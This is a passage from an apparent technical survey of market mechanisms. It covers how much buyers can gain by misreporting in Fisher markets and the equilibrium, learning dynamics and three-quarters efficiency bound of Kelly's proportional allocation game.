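- First take the goods whose prices fell. The other buyers spend at least as much on them as before, even though these goods now bring in less money in total. It follows that the manipulator's new purchases of these goods would have cost no more at the old prices than their old purchases did, which was at most their budget.
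- The prices of the remaining goods did not fall. The manipulator can afford the new amounts of these goods now, so they would also have cost at most one budget at the old prices.

The new bundle would therefore have cost at most twice the budget at the old prices. Since utility is concave, doubling the budget at fixed prices at most doubles utility.

A market with linear utilities comes close to this limit. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, one buyer has 1 percent of the money and values the first good at 0.01 and the second at 0.99. The other buyer has 99 percent of the money and values the first good at 0.0001 and the second at 0.9999. Under truthful reports, the prices are 0.01 and 0.99, and the poor buyer spends everything on the first good for a utility of 0.01. If the poor buyer reports the rich buyer's utility instead, the price of the first good drops to 0.0001. As long as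 the market maker breaks ties in the poor buyer's favor, they can still buy all of the first good and spend the rest of their budget, which is almost all of it, on the second. Their utility then rises to about 0.0198.

The Cobb–Douglas limit comes from a similar misreport. Suppose only the manipulator wants the first of two goods, and can get nearly all of it for almost nothing by claiming to want little of it. The second good has a rich rival buyer, so its price barely changes when the manipulator spends more on it. If the second good's true exponent is α, moving the whole budget to it multiplies the amount bought by 1/α and the utility by (1/α)^α. This utility factor is largest at α = 1/e, or about 0.37, where it equals e^(1/e).

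With Leontief utilities, a misreport can shift the whole price from one good to the other. In another example from the paper, one buyer has two thirds of the money and needs twice as much of the first good as of the second, and the other has the opposite needs. At the truthful equilibrium that Chen and colleagues consider, the first good costs 1 and the second is free. If the first buyer claims to need the goods in the ratio 5 to 4, the first good becomes free and the second costs 1. The first buyer's utility rises by a quarter, and the second buyer's falls by half.

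Buyers with Leontief or Cobb–Douglas utilities never gain by understating their budgets. With gross substitutes, a buyer can at most double their utility by misreporting it, even if they also understate their budget. If utility scales in proportion to the bundle, the bound drops from 2 to 2 − e, where e is the buyer's share of all the money in the market. A buyer with half the money can then raise their utility by at most 50 percent.

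A buyer with a small budget can still gain a lot, because they may be the main buyer of some good. The buyer's share of each good is a better limit on the gain. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016) show in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* that the possible gain shrinks as the buyer's largest share of any good gets smaller. Their bound on the gain factor for a coalition of buyers is 1/(1 − s), where s is the coalition's largest share of any good, so a coalition whose largest share is a fifth can gain at most 25 percent.

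### Markets without a bound, and typical gains

How much a manipulator can gain depends on the form of the utilities. Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper constructs a case in which the rival values additional units of one good highly up to a threshold and much less after that. The manipulator overstates their interest in that good, which drives up its price. The rival keeps buying it up to the threshold and has no money left for the other good, which the manipulator gets cheaply. A manipulator with 10 percent of the money can raise their utility at least fivefold this way, and the factor grows without limit as the manipulator's budget shrinks.

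The limits also fail to hold when users bring goods to the market instead of money. Polak (2016), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, shows that the ratio is then unbounded for all three kinds of utility, because a user's report also affects the value of the users' own goods. In his Cobb–Douglas example, a user who claims to want none of the rival's good makes that good worthless and gets everything. His linear and Leontief examples rely on markets with several equilibria. The ratio compares the worst equilibrium under truthful reports with the best one after a misreport, so part of the measured gain comes from which equilibrium the market reaches. Polak shows that the Cobb–Douglas ratio is at most the number of goods if every user owns some of each good and someone wants each good.

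Chen and colleagues simulated Fisher markets with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, drawing utilities and budgets at random. In each market they tried 1,000 random misreports by one buyer. In some markets none of them helped, and the largest gain in the buyer's utility in any market was 15 percent. A well-informed buyer could probably gain more, since random misreports are rarely close to the best one. But real buyers seldom know the others' utilities and budgets, which they would need to find the best misreport.

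Even if each buyer gains little by misreporting, the group's loss may not be small. Chen and colleagues cite earlier bounds on the loss of total utility when all buyers in a Fisher market misreport. These bounds grow in proportion to √n or n, where n is the number of buyers.

### Related results for fair division

When all budgets are equal, the Fisher market maximizes the product of the buyers' utilities (the Nash welfare), so fair division researchers have also studied its incentive ratio. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) extends the ratio of 2 to cake cutting, in which users divide a single good whose parts they value differently. A truthful mechanism exists for ordinary divisible goods, but it guarantees only 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the maximum Nash welfare.

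Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) study groups that misreport together in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*. In a coalition of c users, one member can gain up to a factor of c + 1 without any other member losing. But the members cannot all gain by more than a factor of 2, so most of the benefit may go to one user, and the others would need another reason to join.

The ratio is also 2 when users share what the money buys. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, study how to split a budget among projects based on which ones each voter approves of. They show that maximizing the product of voters' utilities has an incentive ratio of 2, even if voters can report any concave utility. No rule that meets a fairness condition called average fair share has a lower ratio. In their experiments, some voter could gain by misreporting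 in almost every case, but the gains were small.

### Budgets that only cap the payment

Some users value money but can't pay more than a certain amount. They fall between users who value every bit of money they save and users who have to spend a fixed sum. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2017) studies mechanisms, including Kelly's, in which each of these budget-limited users sends a single number.

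Total utility is a poor measure for these markets. Suppose two users compete for one unit of capacity in Kelly's mechanism. The first values it at 10,000 but can pay at most 1, and the second values it at 100 and has no cap. The first user bids 1 and the second user's best bid is 9, so the first gets a tenth of the capacity and the second gets the rest. Total utility is 1,090 out of a possible 10,000. Raising the first user's value further would not change the bids, so the allocation would stay the same.

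Caragiannis and Voudouris therefore use liquid welfare, which counts each user's utility only up to their budget. In the example, the equilibrium has a liquid welfare of 91, out of a best possible value of about 101. They prove that every equilibrium of Kelly's mechanism achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, and that this bound is exact. Earlier analyses had guaranteed only about 36 and then 38 percent.

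No mechanism of this kind can do much better when there are many users. The proof starts with n users without payment caps who each value a share x of the capacity at x. At equilibrium, user j gets a share dⱼ, and at least one user gets a share d of at most 1/n. The proof then changes every other user's value from x to dⱼ + x and caps their payment at dⱼ. The added constant does not affect their incentives, and none of them was paying more than dⱼ, so the old equilibrium remains one, with a liquid welfare of 1. But these users' values now reach their caps even if they get nothing, so giving all the capacity to the remaining user would raise liquid welfare to 2 − d, which is at least 2 − 1/n. The guarantee therefore cannot exceed two thirds with two users, and this upper bound approaches one half as n grows.

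Caragiannis and Voudouris design two mechanisms for two users that improve on Kelly's. One keeps the rule that users pay what they bid and guarantees about 56 percent of the best liquid welfare. The other uses different payments and guarantees about 65 percent, close to the limit of two thirds.

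## Bidding a single payment: the Kelly game

In Kelly's mechanism, a user chooses only a total payment wᵢ, not the shape of a false curve, so a user shades by paying less. The price is still λ = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/C, and user i gets xᵢ = wᵢ/λ units. If user i cuts the payment by 1 percent, the price falls by 1 percent times xᵢ/C, the user's share of the capacity.

If a user with a fifth of the capacity makes this cut, their payment falls by 1 percent and the price by 0.2 percent, so they get about 0.8 percent less capacity. A user with half of the capacity loses only about 0.5 percent of it by making the same cut. The larger the user's share, the more the cut lowers the price and the less it reduces the capacity they get.

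### The equilibrium condition

If the other users bid W in total, one more unit of money from user i buys C·W/(wᵢ + W)² units of capacity. Since W/(wᵢ + W) equals 1 − xᵢ/C, and (wᵢ + W)/C is the price, this comes to (1 − xᵢ/C)/λ. A price taker expects to get 1/λ. The user should raise the bid until the capacity bought with the last unit of money is worth exactly that much money, which happens when

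Uᵢ′(xᵢ)(1 − xᵢ/C) = λ.

A user who bids nothing must have Uᵢ′(0) ≤ λ. At a Nash equilibrium, these conditions hold for every user at once.

This is the best-response condition from the previous section, Uᵢ′(x) = λ + μᵢx, in another form. Since a bid of w acts as the demand curve w/p, the other users together demand W/p, which leaves C − W/p units for user i. The price along this residual supply is W/(C − x), and its slope is

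μᵢ = λ/(C − xᵢ).

When users report whole curves, the price impact depends on how steep the rivals' curves are, and a user has to estimate that impact by experiment. In the Kelly game, a user can calculate it from the price, the capacity and their own amount.

### Two identical users

In the running example, two users with marginal utility 10 − x share 10 units. As price takers, they each bid 25, and the price is 5. If one keeps bidding 25, the other's best reply (the bid that maximizes its payoff, given the other bids) is about 14.7, which lowers the price to 3.97. In this example, the best reply to a rival's bid of W is (10W)^⅔ − W.

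| | Both are price takers | One replies optimally | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids | 25 and 25 | 14.7 and 25 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
| Price | 5 | 3.97 | 2.5 |
| Amounts | 5 and 5 | 3.70 and 6.30 | 5 and 5 |
| Payoffs | 12.5 and 12.5 | 15.5 and 18.2 | 25 and 25 |
| Operator's revenue | 50 | 39.7 | 25 |
| Total utility | 75 | 73.3 | 75 |

Shading yields a little less here than against a truthful rival who reports a whole curve, where the best payoff was 16.7. The rival spends 25 on capacity at any price, so the price cannot drop below 2.5 even if the other user bids nothing. Against the reported curve 10 − x, a user could push the price to zero.

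At equilibrium both users bid 12.5. At the margin, a unit of money buys 0.2 units of capacity, and capacity is worth 5 per unit, so neither user gains by changing their bid. The price and the operator's revenue are half their price-taking levels, and each user's payoff is double. Total utility is unchanged because two equal bids split the capacity equally, whatever their size.

Both users would be even better off if they each bid 1, since they would still get 5 units each, at a price of 0.2. But the best reply to a bid of 1 is about 3.6, because a user can then take a lot of capacity from the rival for little money. Competition pushes the bids back up to 12.5.

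### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

Hajek and Gopalakrishnan proved in 2002 that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium whenever two or more users share the capacity. They assumed that the utilities are concave, smooth and always increasing. They also showed that the equilibrium allocation maximizes a total, just as the price-taking allocation does, but with each utility Uᵢ replaced by a modified utility

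Vᵢ(x) = (1 − x/C)·Uᵢ(x) + (x/C)·(the average of Uᵢ between 0 and x).

Johari and Tsitsiklis interpret this as an expected value. With probability 1 − x/C the user gets x units, and otherwise a random amount between 0 and x. In the two-user example, 5 units have a true utility of 37.5 but a modified utility of about 29.2.

The slope of Vᵢ is Uᵢ′(x)(1 − x/C), the left side of the equilibrium condition. Price-anticipating users with utilities Uᵢ therefore reach the same equilibrium as price takers with utilities Vᵢ. The discount on marginal utility equals the user's share of capacity, x/C, so it affects large users most.

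Johari and Tsitsiklis give a full proof, which goes roughly as follows.

1. At any equilibrium, at least two users bid a positive amount. If only one did, that user could pay a little less and still get everything. If nobody did, any user could take all the capacity with a tiny bid.
2. When someone else is bidding, a user's payoff is a strictly concave function of their own bid. There is only one best reply, and the condition above identifies it.
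3. The slope of Vᵢ is positive and strictly decreasing until the user has all the capacity. This is true even if Uᵢ is a straight line.
4. The sum of the Vᵢ is therefore strictly concave, so only one division of the capacity maximizes it. Its KKT conditions are the equilibrium conditions, and they also determine a unique price λ.
5. In this division, at least two users get some capacity. If one user had all of it, the factor 1 − x/C would be zero and the price would be too. But the other users value their first unit at more than zero, so their conditions would fail.
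6. The bids wᵢ = λxᵢ are then an equilibrium. Any other equilibrium would satisfy the same conditions, so it would have the same amounts and price, and the same bids.

The sum of the Vᵢ is not a potential function, as Johari and Tsitsiklis point out. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's choices rises whenever one user changes their choice to improve their own payoff. Here, the sum can fall instead. When both users in the example bid 25, they split the capacity equally, and the sum of the modified utilities is at its maximum of 58.3. If one user then switches to their best reply of 14.7, their payoff rises by about 3, but the sum falls to 56.6. The theorem therefore does not show that users who keep adjusting their bids will reach the equilibrium.

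Johari and Tsitsiklis list earlier versions of the theorem. Gibbens and Kelly (1999) proved it for linear utilities, and La and Anantharam (2000) proved it for general utilities when every bid must lie between a positive minimum and a finite maximum.

### A lone bidder

The theorem requires at least two users because a lone user has no best bid. Any positive bid buys the whole capacity, so half that bid would always be better, but a bid of zero buys nothing. The payoff jumps at zero, so the user can get as close as they like to its upper limit without reaching it.

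Maheswaran and Başar proposed one fix, which is to add a small fixed amount to the total of the bids when setting the price, as if the operator were bidding too. Suppose a lone user with marginal utility 10 − x faces 10 units and the operator adds 0.01. The user's best bid is then about 0.21, which buys about 9.5 units at a price of about 0.02 and leaves the other half unit idle.

On a network, the same jump can rule out an equilibrium even with many users. Suppose users bid separately for each of the two links in Johari and Tsitsiklis's earlier example, which differ in size, and every user needs equal capacity on both. If anyone bids on the larger link, some user gets more capacity there than they can use and could lower that bid without losing anything. If nobody bids on the larger link, nobody can use the smaller one either. Then either some users are paying for capacity they can't use,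 or nobody is bidding at all and any user could get all the capacity with a tiny bid on each link. Johari and Tsitsiklis restore the equilibrium by letting a user request capacity for free on a link where nobody else is paying.

### How far the price falls

The two sets of conditions imply that the equilibrium price is strictly below the price-taking price if at least two users share the capacity. Let λ and xᵢ be the price and amounts with price takers, and λ̂ and x̂ᵢ those at the equilibrium of the game.

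Suppose that λ̂ were at least λ. Every user who gets capacity in the game has marginal utility λ̂/(1 − x̂ᵢ/C), which is above λ̂ and therefore above λ. When users are price takers, no user's marginal utility is above λ. Marginal utility never rises with the amount, so every user who gets capacity in the game would get strictly more as a price taker (x̂ᵢ < xᵢ). The price takers' amounts would then add up to more than C, which is impossible.

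A similar argument limits the fall. If s is the largest share that any user has at the equilibrium, then

λ̂ ≥ (1 − s)λ.

Otherwise, every user's marginal utility in the game would be below λ. Every user who gets capacity as a price taker would then get more in the game, and the total would exceed C. With ten identical users, the price in the game can therefore be at most 10 percent below the price-taking level.

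When one user dominates, the price can fall almost to zero. Take the earlier example with linear utilities, where one unit of capacity is worth 1 to the high-value user and a < 1 to the low-value user, and the price-taking price is 1. The equilibrium conditions are

1 − x₁ = λ and a(1 − x₂) = λ,

where x₁ is the high-value user's amount. Since x₁ + x₂ = 1, the price is a/(1 + a), and the high-value user gets 1/(1 + a) units. This price is less than a, which is why the low-value user also buys some.

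| Low value (a) | Equilibrium price | High-value user's amount | High-value user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When users reported whole curves, the high-value user could keep the entire unit and lower the price to just above a. With a = 0.6, a report of 0.61 gave a payoff of 0.39. In the Kelly game the price falls further, to 0.375, but the high-value user loses three eighths of the capacity and gets almost the same payoff.

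Total utility is now below its maximum because the low-value user holds capacity that is worth more to the high-value user. With a = 0.6, total utility is 0.85 instead of 1. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that it is at least three quarters of the maximum in every Kelly game.

### Finding the equilibrium by taking turns

To calculate the equilibrium, a user needs to know everyone's utility. But if the market runs repeatedly, a user needs much less information to make a best reply. The user can work out the others' total bid from the price and their own bid, since W = λC − wᵢ.

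If both users in the two-user example start with the price-taking bid of 25 and repeatedly make their best reply to the other's last bid, their bids fall to 14.7, 13.1, 12.7 and then 12.6. Near the equilibrium bid of 12.5, the remaining distance shrinks to about a third of its previous size each time.

With linear utilities, best replies do not always settle down. The Kelly game is then the same as a lottery contest, in which people spend money to win a prize and each person's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, give the example of Bitcoin mining, where a miner's chance of earning the next reward is proportional to the miner's computing power. They study users who make best replies one at a time. If all users value the capacity equally, the bids quickly approach the equilibrium. For more than two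 users, Ghosh and Goldberg assume that a random user moves at each step, and the expected number of steps needed to get close to the equilibrium grows only slightly faster than the number of users.

If two users value the capacity very differently, the bids can cycle forever. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 1 to the low-value user and 6.25 to the high-value user. A bid of zero has no best reply, so Ghosh and Goldberg assume that a user facing no competition bids a fixed token amount, here 0.25.

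1. The high-value user bids 0.25, and the low-value user replies with 0.25.
2. The high-value user raises their bid to 1.
3. The capacity would now cost the low-value user at least as much as it is worth to them, so they drop out.
4. The high-value user has no competition and cuts their bid back to 0.25, and the cycle starts again.

The total of the bids, which is the price of the whole capacity, moves between 0.25 and 1.25 without converging. At equilibrium the bids would be about 0.74 and 0.12, for a price of 0.86.

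Ghosh and Goldberg found such cycles whenever one user values the capacity at least 6.25 times as much as the other, though only for some token amounts. For ratios below 6.25 their simulations converged, but they did not prove that this always happens. The cycles depend on users jumping straight to their best reply. In *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024), Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg prove that if users instead move smoothly toward their best reply, the bids converge to equilibrium exponentially fast, even when users value the capacity differently.

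### Learning with logarithmic utilities

Ben Mazziane, Altman and their co-authors prove convergence for other utilities and learning rules in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*. They mostly study utilities of the form aᵢ log x, which they derive from wireless networks. Suppose several service providers buy bandwidth from one infrastructure owner, and each balances speed and fairness among its customers by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of their data rates. A provider with aᵢ customers then values bandwidth x at aᵢ log x plus a term that does not depend on the bids.

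With this utility, a price taker bids aᵢ at any price, which reports the utility exactly. In equilibrium, user i bids aᵢ(1 − xᵢ/C), shading the bid by a fraction equal to their share of the capacity. Ten identical users with aᵢ = 100 bid 90 each.

The researchers consider users who each know their own utility and see the total of the others' bids after every round. The users all bid at the same time, and each bid has to lie between a minimum and a budget. The main learning rules are:

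- **Best reply.** Bid whatever would have been best against the others' last bids.
- **Gradient steps.** Move the bid a little in the direction that would have raised the last payoff.
- **Dual averaging.** Add up these directions over all past rounds, and set the bid in proportion to the sum.

Gradient steps and dual averaging have a "no-regret" guarantee. Whatever the other users do, the user's average payoff ends up at least about as high as what the best fixed bid would have earned. Best replies have no such guarantee, but they don't require the user to choose a step size.

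If all users follow the same rule, the researchers prove the following for logarithmic utilities:

- Gradient steps converge to the equilibrium if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, faster than 1/√t but no faster than 1/t, where t is the round. Users can scale their steps differently.
- With dual averaging, the average distance from equilibrium over T rounds, measured by how strongly users' payoffs still pull them toward it, is at most proportional to 1/√T. The bound gets worse as the minimum bid gets smaller, because logarithmic utilities are very steep near zero.
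- Best replies converge exponentially fast if the minimum bid is high enough. With identical users and aᵢ = 100, the formula requires a minimum of about 12 for two users and 16 for ten.

They also simulated the game with aᵢ = 100 for every user, a minimum bid of 1 and a budget of 400. The table gives the number of rounds until the bids were within 0.00001 of the users' best replies.

| Learning rule | 2 users | 10 users | 20 users |
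|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient steps, shrinking | 37 | 19 | 20 |
| Gradient steps, fixed size | 122 | 240 | 252 |
| Dual averaging, fixed step size | 195 | 311 | 330 |
| Dual averaging, shrinking step size | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

Best replies converged much faster than the other methods, even though the minimum bid was far below what the theorem requires. Gradient steps that shrank like 1/√t also converged, although that rate is slightly too slow for the proof to apply. The theorems' conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Best replies were also the least sensitive to differences between users. When the researchers gave ten users weights from 100 down to about 10, best replies took 8 rounds, while shrinking gradient steps took 533, up from 19.

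In simulations by Caragiannis and colleagues, learning users' bids also approached the equilibrium under Kelly's rule and related price rules. For linear utilities, *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* cites a 2009 proof by Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav that if every user follows a no-regret rule, not necessarily the same one, each user's average payoff approaches its equilibrium value. This result doesn't guarantee that the bids themselves settle.

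With logarithmic utilities, the bids may not reach the equilibrium when users follow different rules. The researchers simulated ten identical users, some making best replies and the rest using gradient steps or dual averaging. With one or eight users making best replies, the bids seemed to settle, but not at the equilibrium. With nine, the one remaining user's bid kept swinging, and that user's payoff repeatedly fell well below its equilibrium level. Averaged over time, though, payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 were between 0.64 and 0.67 in every mix, close to the equilibrium payoff of about 0.655.

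## How much total utility is lost: the three-quarters bound

The efficiency ratio is the total true utility at equilibrium divided by the largest total that any division could achieve. It was 85 percent in the Kelly game when two users with linear utilities valued the capacity at 1 and 0.6 per unit. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that it never falls below three quarters for a single capacity. Researchers often quote the reciprocal of this bound, a "price of anarchy" of 4/3, and Caragiannis and colleagues still give this figure as the guarantee for Kelly's mechanism.

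### What the theorem assumes

If at least two users share the capacity and every Uᵢ is concave, strictly increasing and smooth, with Uᵢ(0) ≥ 0, then the total true utility at the Nash equilibrium is at least 3/4 of the maximum. No larger constant works, because in some games with linear utilities the ratio is arbitrarily close to 3/4.

The theorem fails without the condition Uᵢ(0) ≥ 0. Suppose each of the two linear users has a fixed connection cost of 0.4, however much capacity they get. This cost doesn't change either user's best bid, so the equilibrium stays the same. But total utility at equilibrium drops from 0.85 to 0.05 and the maximum drops from 1 to 0.2, so the efficiency ratio is 25 percent.

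### A quick proof of one half

The modified utilities Vᵢ from the previous section give a weaker bound with a short proof. Vᵢ(x) is a weighted average of Uᵢ(x) and the average of Uᵢ between 0 and x. Since Uᵢ is increasing, this average is at most Uᵢ(x), so Vᵢ(x) is too. Uᵢ is also concave with Uᵢ(0) ≥ 0, so its graph between 0 and x lies on or above the straight line from the origin to its value at x. The average height of that line is Uᵢ(x)/2, so Vᵢ(x) is at least half of Uᵢ(x).

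Let xᵢ* be the amounts in the best division and x̂ᵢ those at equilibrium. The equilibrium maximizes the sum of the Vᵢ, so

½ ΣUᵢ(xᵢ*) ≤ ΣVᵢ(xᵢ*) ≤ ΣVᵢ(x̂ᵢ) ≤ ΣUᵢ(x̂ᵢ).

The bound of one half is too pessimistic because the inequalities at the two ends of this chain cannot both be close to equalities. The left one is an equality only if one user with linear utility gets all the capacity in the best division. The right one is close to an equality only if every user has a tiny share at equilibrium. But if the high-value user has a tiny share, the price must be close to that user's value per unit. The other users must then value the capacity almost as much, so little utility is lost.

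### Replacing the curves with straight lines

To get the exact bound, Johari and Tsitsiklis first show that the worst case has linear utilities. The equilibrium conditions depend on each utility only through its slope at the equilibrium amount, αᵢ = Uᵢ′(x̂ᵢ), so replacing every Uᵢ with the line αᵢx does not move the equilibrium. The efficiency ratio can only go down, which we can see by making the replacement in two steps.

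1. Replace each curve with its tangent at x̂ᵢ. The tangent touches the curve there, so the equilibrium total is the same. Everywhere else the tangent lies on or above the curve, so the maximum can only rise.
2. Lower each tangent until it passes through the origin. Since Uᵢ(0) ≥ 0, no tangent has to move up. This subtracts the same amount from the equilibrium total and from the maximum, which lowers any ratio below 1.

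For example, suppose two users with marginal utilities 15 − x and 10 − x share 10 units. The best division is 7.5 and 2.5 units, at a price of 7.5. In the Kelly game they get 6 and 4 units at a price of 3.6, and their marginal utilities at these amounts are 9 and 6.

| Utilities | Total at equilibrium | Maximum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True curves | 104 | 106.25 | 0.979 |
| Tangents | 104 | 116 | 0.897 |
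| Lines through the origin | 78 | 90 | 0.867 |

The actual loss in this game is only 2 percent, far less than with straight-line utilities. When marginal utility falls as a user gets more, giving a few units to the wrong user reduces total utility only slightly, because the two users value those units almost equally.

### Finding the worst case

We can now choose units so that the capacity is 1 and the highest slope is 1. The maximum total is then also 1, since the best division gives everything to the high-value user. Let d be the amount this user gets at equilibrium. The equilibrium condition makes the price 1 − d, so any other user who gets xᵢ units must have slope

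αᵢ = (1 − d)/(1 − xᵢ).

The total utility at equilibrium is therefore

d + Σ (1 − d)xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ), summing over the other users.

Johari and Tsitsiklis look for the smallest value this total can take.

- For a given d, the sum is smallest when the others split the remaining 1 − d equally, because xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ) rises faster and faster with xᵢ.
- Adding more of these users lowers the total further. Each one's share shrinks, so their slopes fall toward the price. In the limit the total is d + (1 − d)².
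- This expression is smallest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The loss in the limit is 1 − d − (1 − d)², or d(1 − d), because the other users hold 1 − d units and each unit is worth d less to them than to the high-value user. The loss is small when d is close to 1, because the other users hold very little, and when d is close to 0, because they value the capacity almost as much as the high-value user does. It is largest at d = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

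In the worst case, one user values the capacity at 1 per unit and a large crowd of small users values it at just over 1/2. The high-value user bids 1/4 and gets half of the capacity, and the crowd bids 1/4 in total and gets the other half. The price is 1/2, whereas price takers would have paid 1. Total utility is about 3/4, with 1/2 from the high-value user and about 1/4 from the crowd.

The high-value user would get more value from the crowd's half than the crowd does, but buying more would raise the price of the half they already have. At the equilibrium, the price impact μ is 1, so an extra unit costs them 1/2 for the unit itself and another 1/2 through the higher price, which together equal what the unit is worth to them. Each member of the crowd has almost no price impact and buys until the price about equals their value for another unit.

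The minimum for a fixed number of users comes from the same formula before taking the limit:

| Users | Value per unit to each of the others | High-value user's amount | Price | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.633 | 0.367 | 0.798 |
| 5 | 0.472 | 0.578 | 0.422 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.462 | 0.763 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.751 |
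| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With two users, the total is 2d + 1/d − 2, which has a minimum of 2√2 − 2 at d = 1/√2. Two linear users therefore lose at most about 17 percent of the maximum total utility. This worst case occurs when the low-value user's value is 0.414, and the loss is smaller if the two users' values are closer together or further apart. If the low-value user's value is 0.1, for example, total utility is 0.918, because that user gets only an eleventh of the capacity.

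Adding users makes the worst case worse. This does not mean that large markets are inefficient, because one user keeps at least half of the capacity in every row of the table.

Roughgarden and Tardos found the same factor of 4/3 in 2002 for a different problem, in which drivers each choose their fastest route and the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. Johari and Tsitsiklis left open whether the two results are related. In *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015), Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang credit Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses with showing a connection that also covers utilities that are not concave. But the loss in routing can be arbitrarily large when delays are not linear, while the bound of three quarters holds for every concave utility.

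### What the bound leaves out

The theorem limits the loss of total utility, but the price and the operator's revenue can fall much further. In the game with marginal utilities 15 − x and 10 − x, the price drops by more than half while total utility drops by 2 percent. With two linear users with values 1 and 0.01, the price and the revenue drop by 99 percent while total utility drops by 1 percent. Payments cancel out of total utility, so a large transfer from the operator to the users does not count as a loss.

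Users can have a reason to shade their bids even when the efficiency ratio is high. In the running example, the two identical users lose no total utility at equilibrium, yet either would be worse off going back to the price-taking bid.

The guarantee also applies only at a Nash equilibrium, as *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* points out. The previous section described a cycle of best replies between users who value the whole capacity at 6.25 and 1. When both bid 0.25 in that cycle, they split the capacity equally, and total utility is 58 percent of the maximum, compared with 88 percent at the game's equilibrium.

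### Networks

On a network, users bid separately on each link and send as much traffic as the capacity they buy allows. An equilibrium may not exist, as in the earlier example where two links differ in size and every user needs equal capacity on both.

In Johari and Tsitsiklis's fix, each user sends a requested amount along with each bid. A link uses the requests only if nobody pays for it, granting them if they fit within its capacity and otherwise giving nobody anything. Suppose two users, each with marginal utility 10 − x, need both a 10-unit link and a 12-unit link. Both users now bid 12.5 on the smaller link and nothing on the larger one, where they each request 5 units.

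With this change an equilibrium always exists. The proof applies Maheswaran and Başar's fix for the lone bidder to every link by adding a small amount ε to the total of the bids. This altered game has an equilibrium by a standard fixed-point theorem, and the limit of these equilibria as ε shrinks to zero is an equilibrium of the repaired game. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved uniqueness only for the case where all links have the same capacity and each user has a single fixed route.

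Every equilibrium of the repaired game still has at least three quarters of the maximum total utility. The proof again replaces utilities with linear functions.

1. Treat a user's utility as a function of the amounts they hold on all the links. This function is concave, so a linear function can touch it at the equilibrium and lie on or above it elsewhere. The linear function assigns the user a fixed value per unit on each link.
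2. A linear utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each link. The network game therefore splits into independent single-link games with the same bids.
3. Each of these games has at least three quarters of its own maximum, so their sum does too. Going back to the true utilities can only raise the ratio.

The first step takes some care when the utility has a kink, because many linear functions touch it there. In the two-link example, a user who holds 5 units on each link gains nothing from a sixth unit on only one link, but loses by giving up a unit on either. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that at least one of the linear functions leaves the equilibrium unchanged. In this example, that function gives each user a value of 5 per unit on the smaller link and zero on the larger one, so the larger link drops out of the comparison.

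The three-quarters bound is also exact for networks, since a single link is itself a network, so adding links does not make the worst case any worse. The argument does not depend on the goods being links, so it also applies to firms that bid on several raw materials, provided each firm's profit is concave and nondecreasing in the amounts it gets.

### When the supply can grow

In some markets the operator can supply more at a higher cost. Johari and Tsitsiklis, with Shie Mannor, studied a version of Kelly's mechanism in which the price equals the marginal cost of the total supply. Users still name their payments, and the operator chooses the supply at which price times quantity equals the total of the bids. If users are price takers, the outcome maximizes aggregate surplus, which is total utility minus the cost of supply.

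Shading now has less effect on the price because the operator supplies less when bids fall. If marginal cost rises linearly from zero, a 1 percent cut in total bids lowers the price by only about half a percent.

However, the loss can be larger than with a fixed capacity. If marginal cost is convex and rises from zero, the surplus at any equilibrium is at least 4√2 − 5, or about 66 percent, of the maximum, so up to about 34 percent can be lost. In the worst case, marginal cost rises in a straight line to about 0.586 at a supply of 1 and then increases very steeply. One user values each unit at 1, and many other users value each unit at about 0.586.

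| | Equilibrium | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| High-value user's amount | 0.414 | 1 |
| Crowd's amount | 0.586 | 0 |
| Total utility | 0.757 | 1 |
| Cost of supply | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Surplus | 0.464 | 0.707 |

Total utility is still about three quarters of its maximum. The ratio falls to 66 percent because the same cost is subtracted from both the actual and maximum totals, as the fixed connection costs were in the earlier example.

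For less abrupt cost curves, the largest possible loss is close to 25 percent. With a straight-line marginal cost it is 7/27, or about 26 percent, and in that worst case shading also leaves the supply a third below its level in the best outcome. If marginal cost is proportional to the supply raised to a power B, the largest possible loss falls toward 25 percent as B grows and the curve becomes more like a fixed capacity. But a steep curve does not always keep the loss near 25 percent, since the abrupt curve in the earlier worst case also gives a nearly fixed capacity of 1.

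The bound of 66 percent carries over to networks in which users bid separately on each link, by the same argument as before.

### Users who do not know each other's utilities

A user who has seen the price can work out their best bid without knowing the others' utilities. But if everyone bids once, without seeing the others' bids, each user can only guess what the others will do. The usual model assumes that each user knows their own utility and the probability distributions from which the others' utilities are drawn. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, every user's bid maximizes their expected payoff given this information. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *Bayesian Proportional Resource Allocation Games*, proved that the Kelly game has such an equilibrium.

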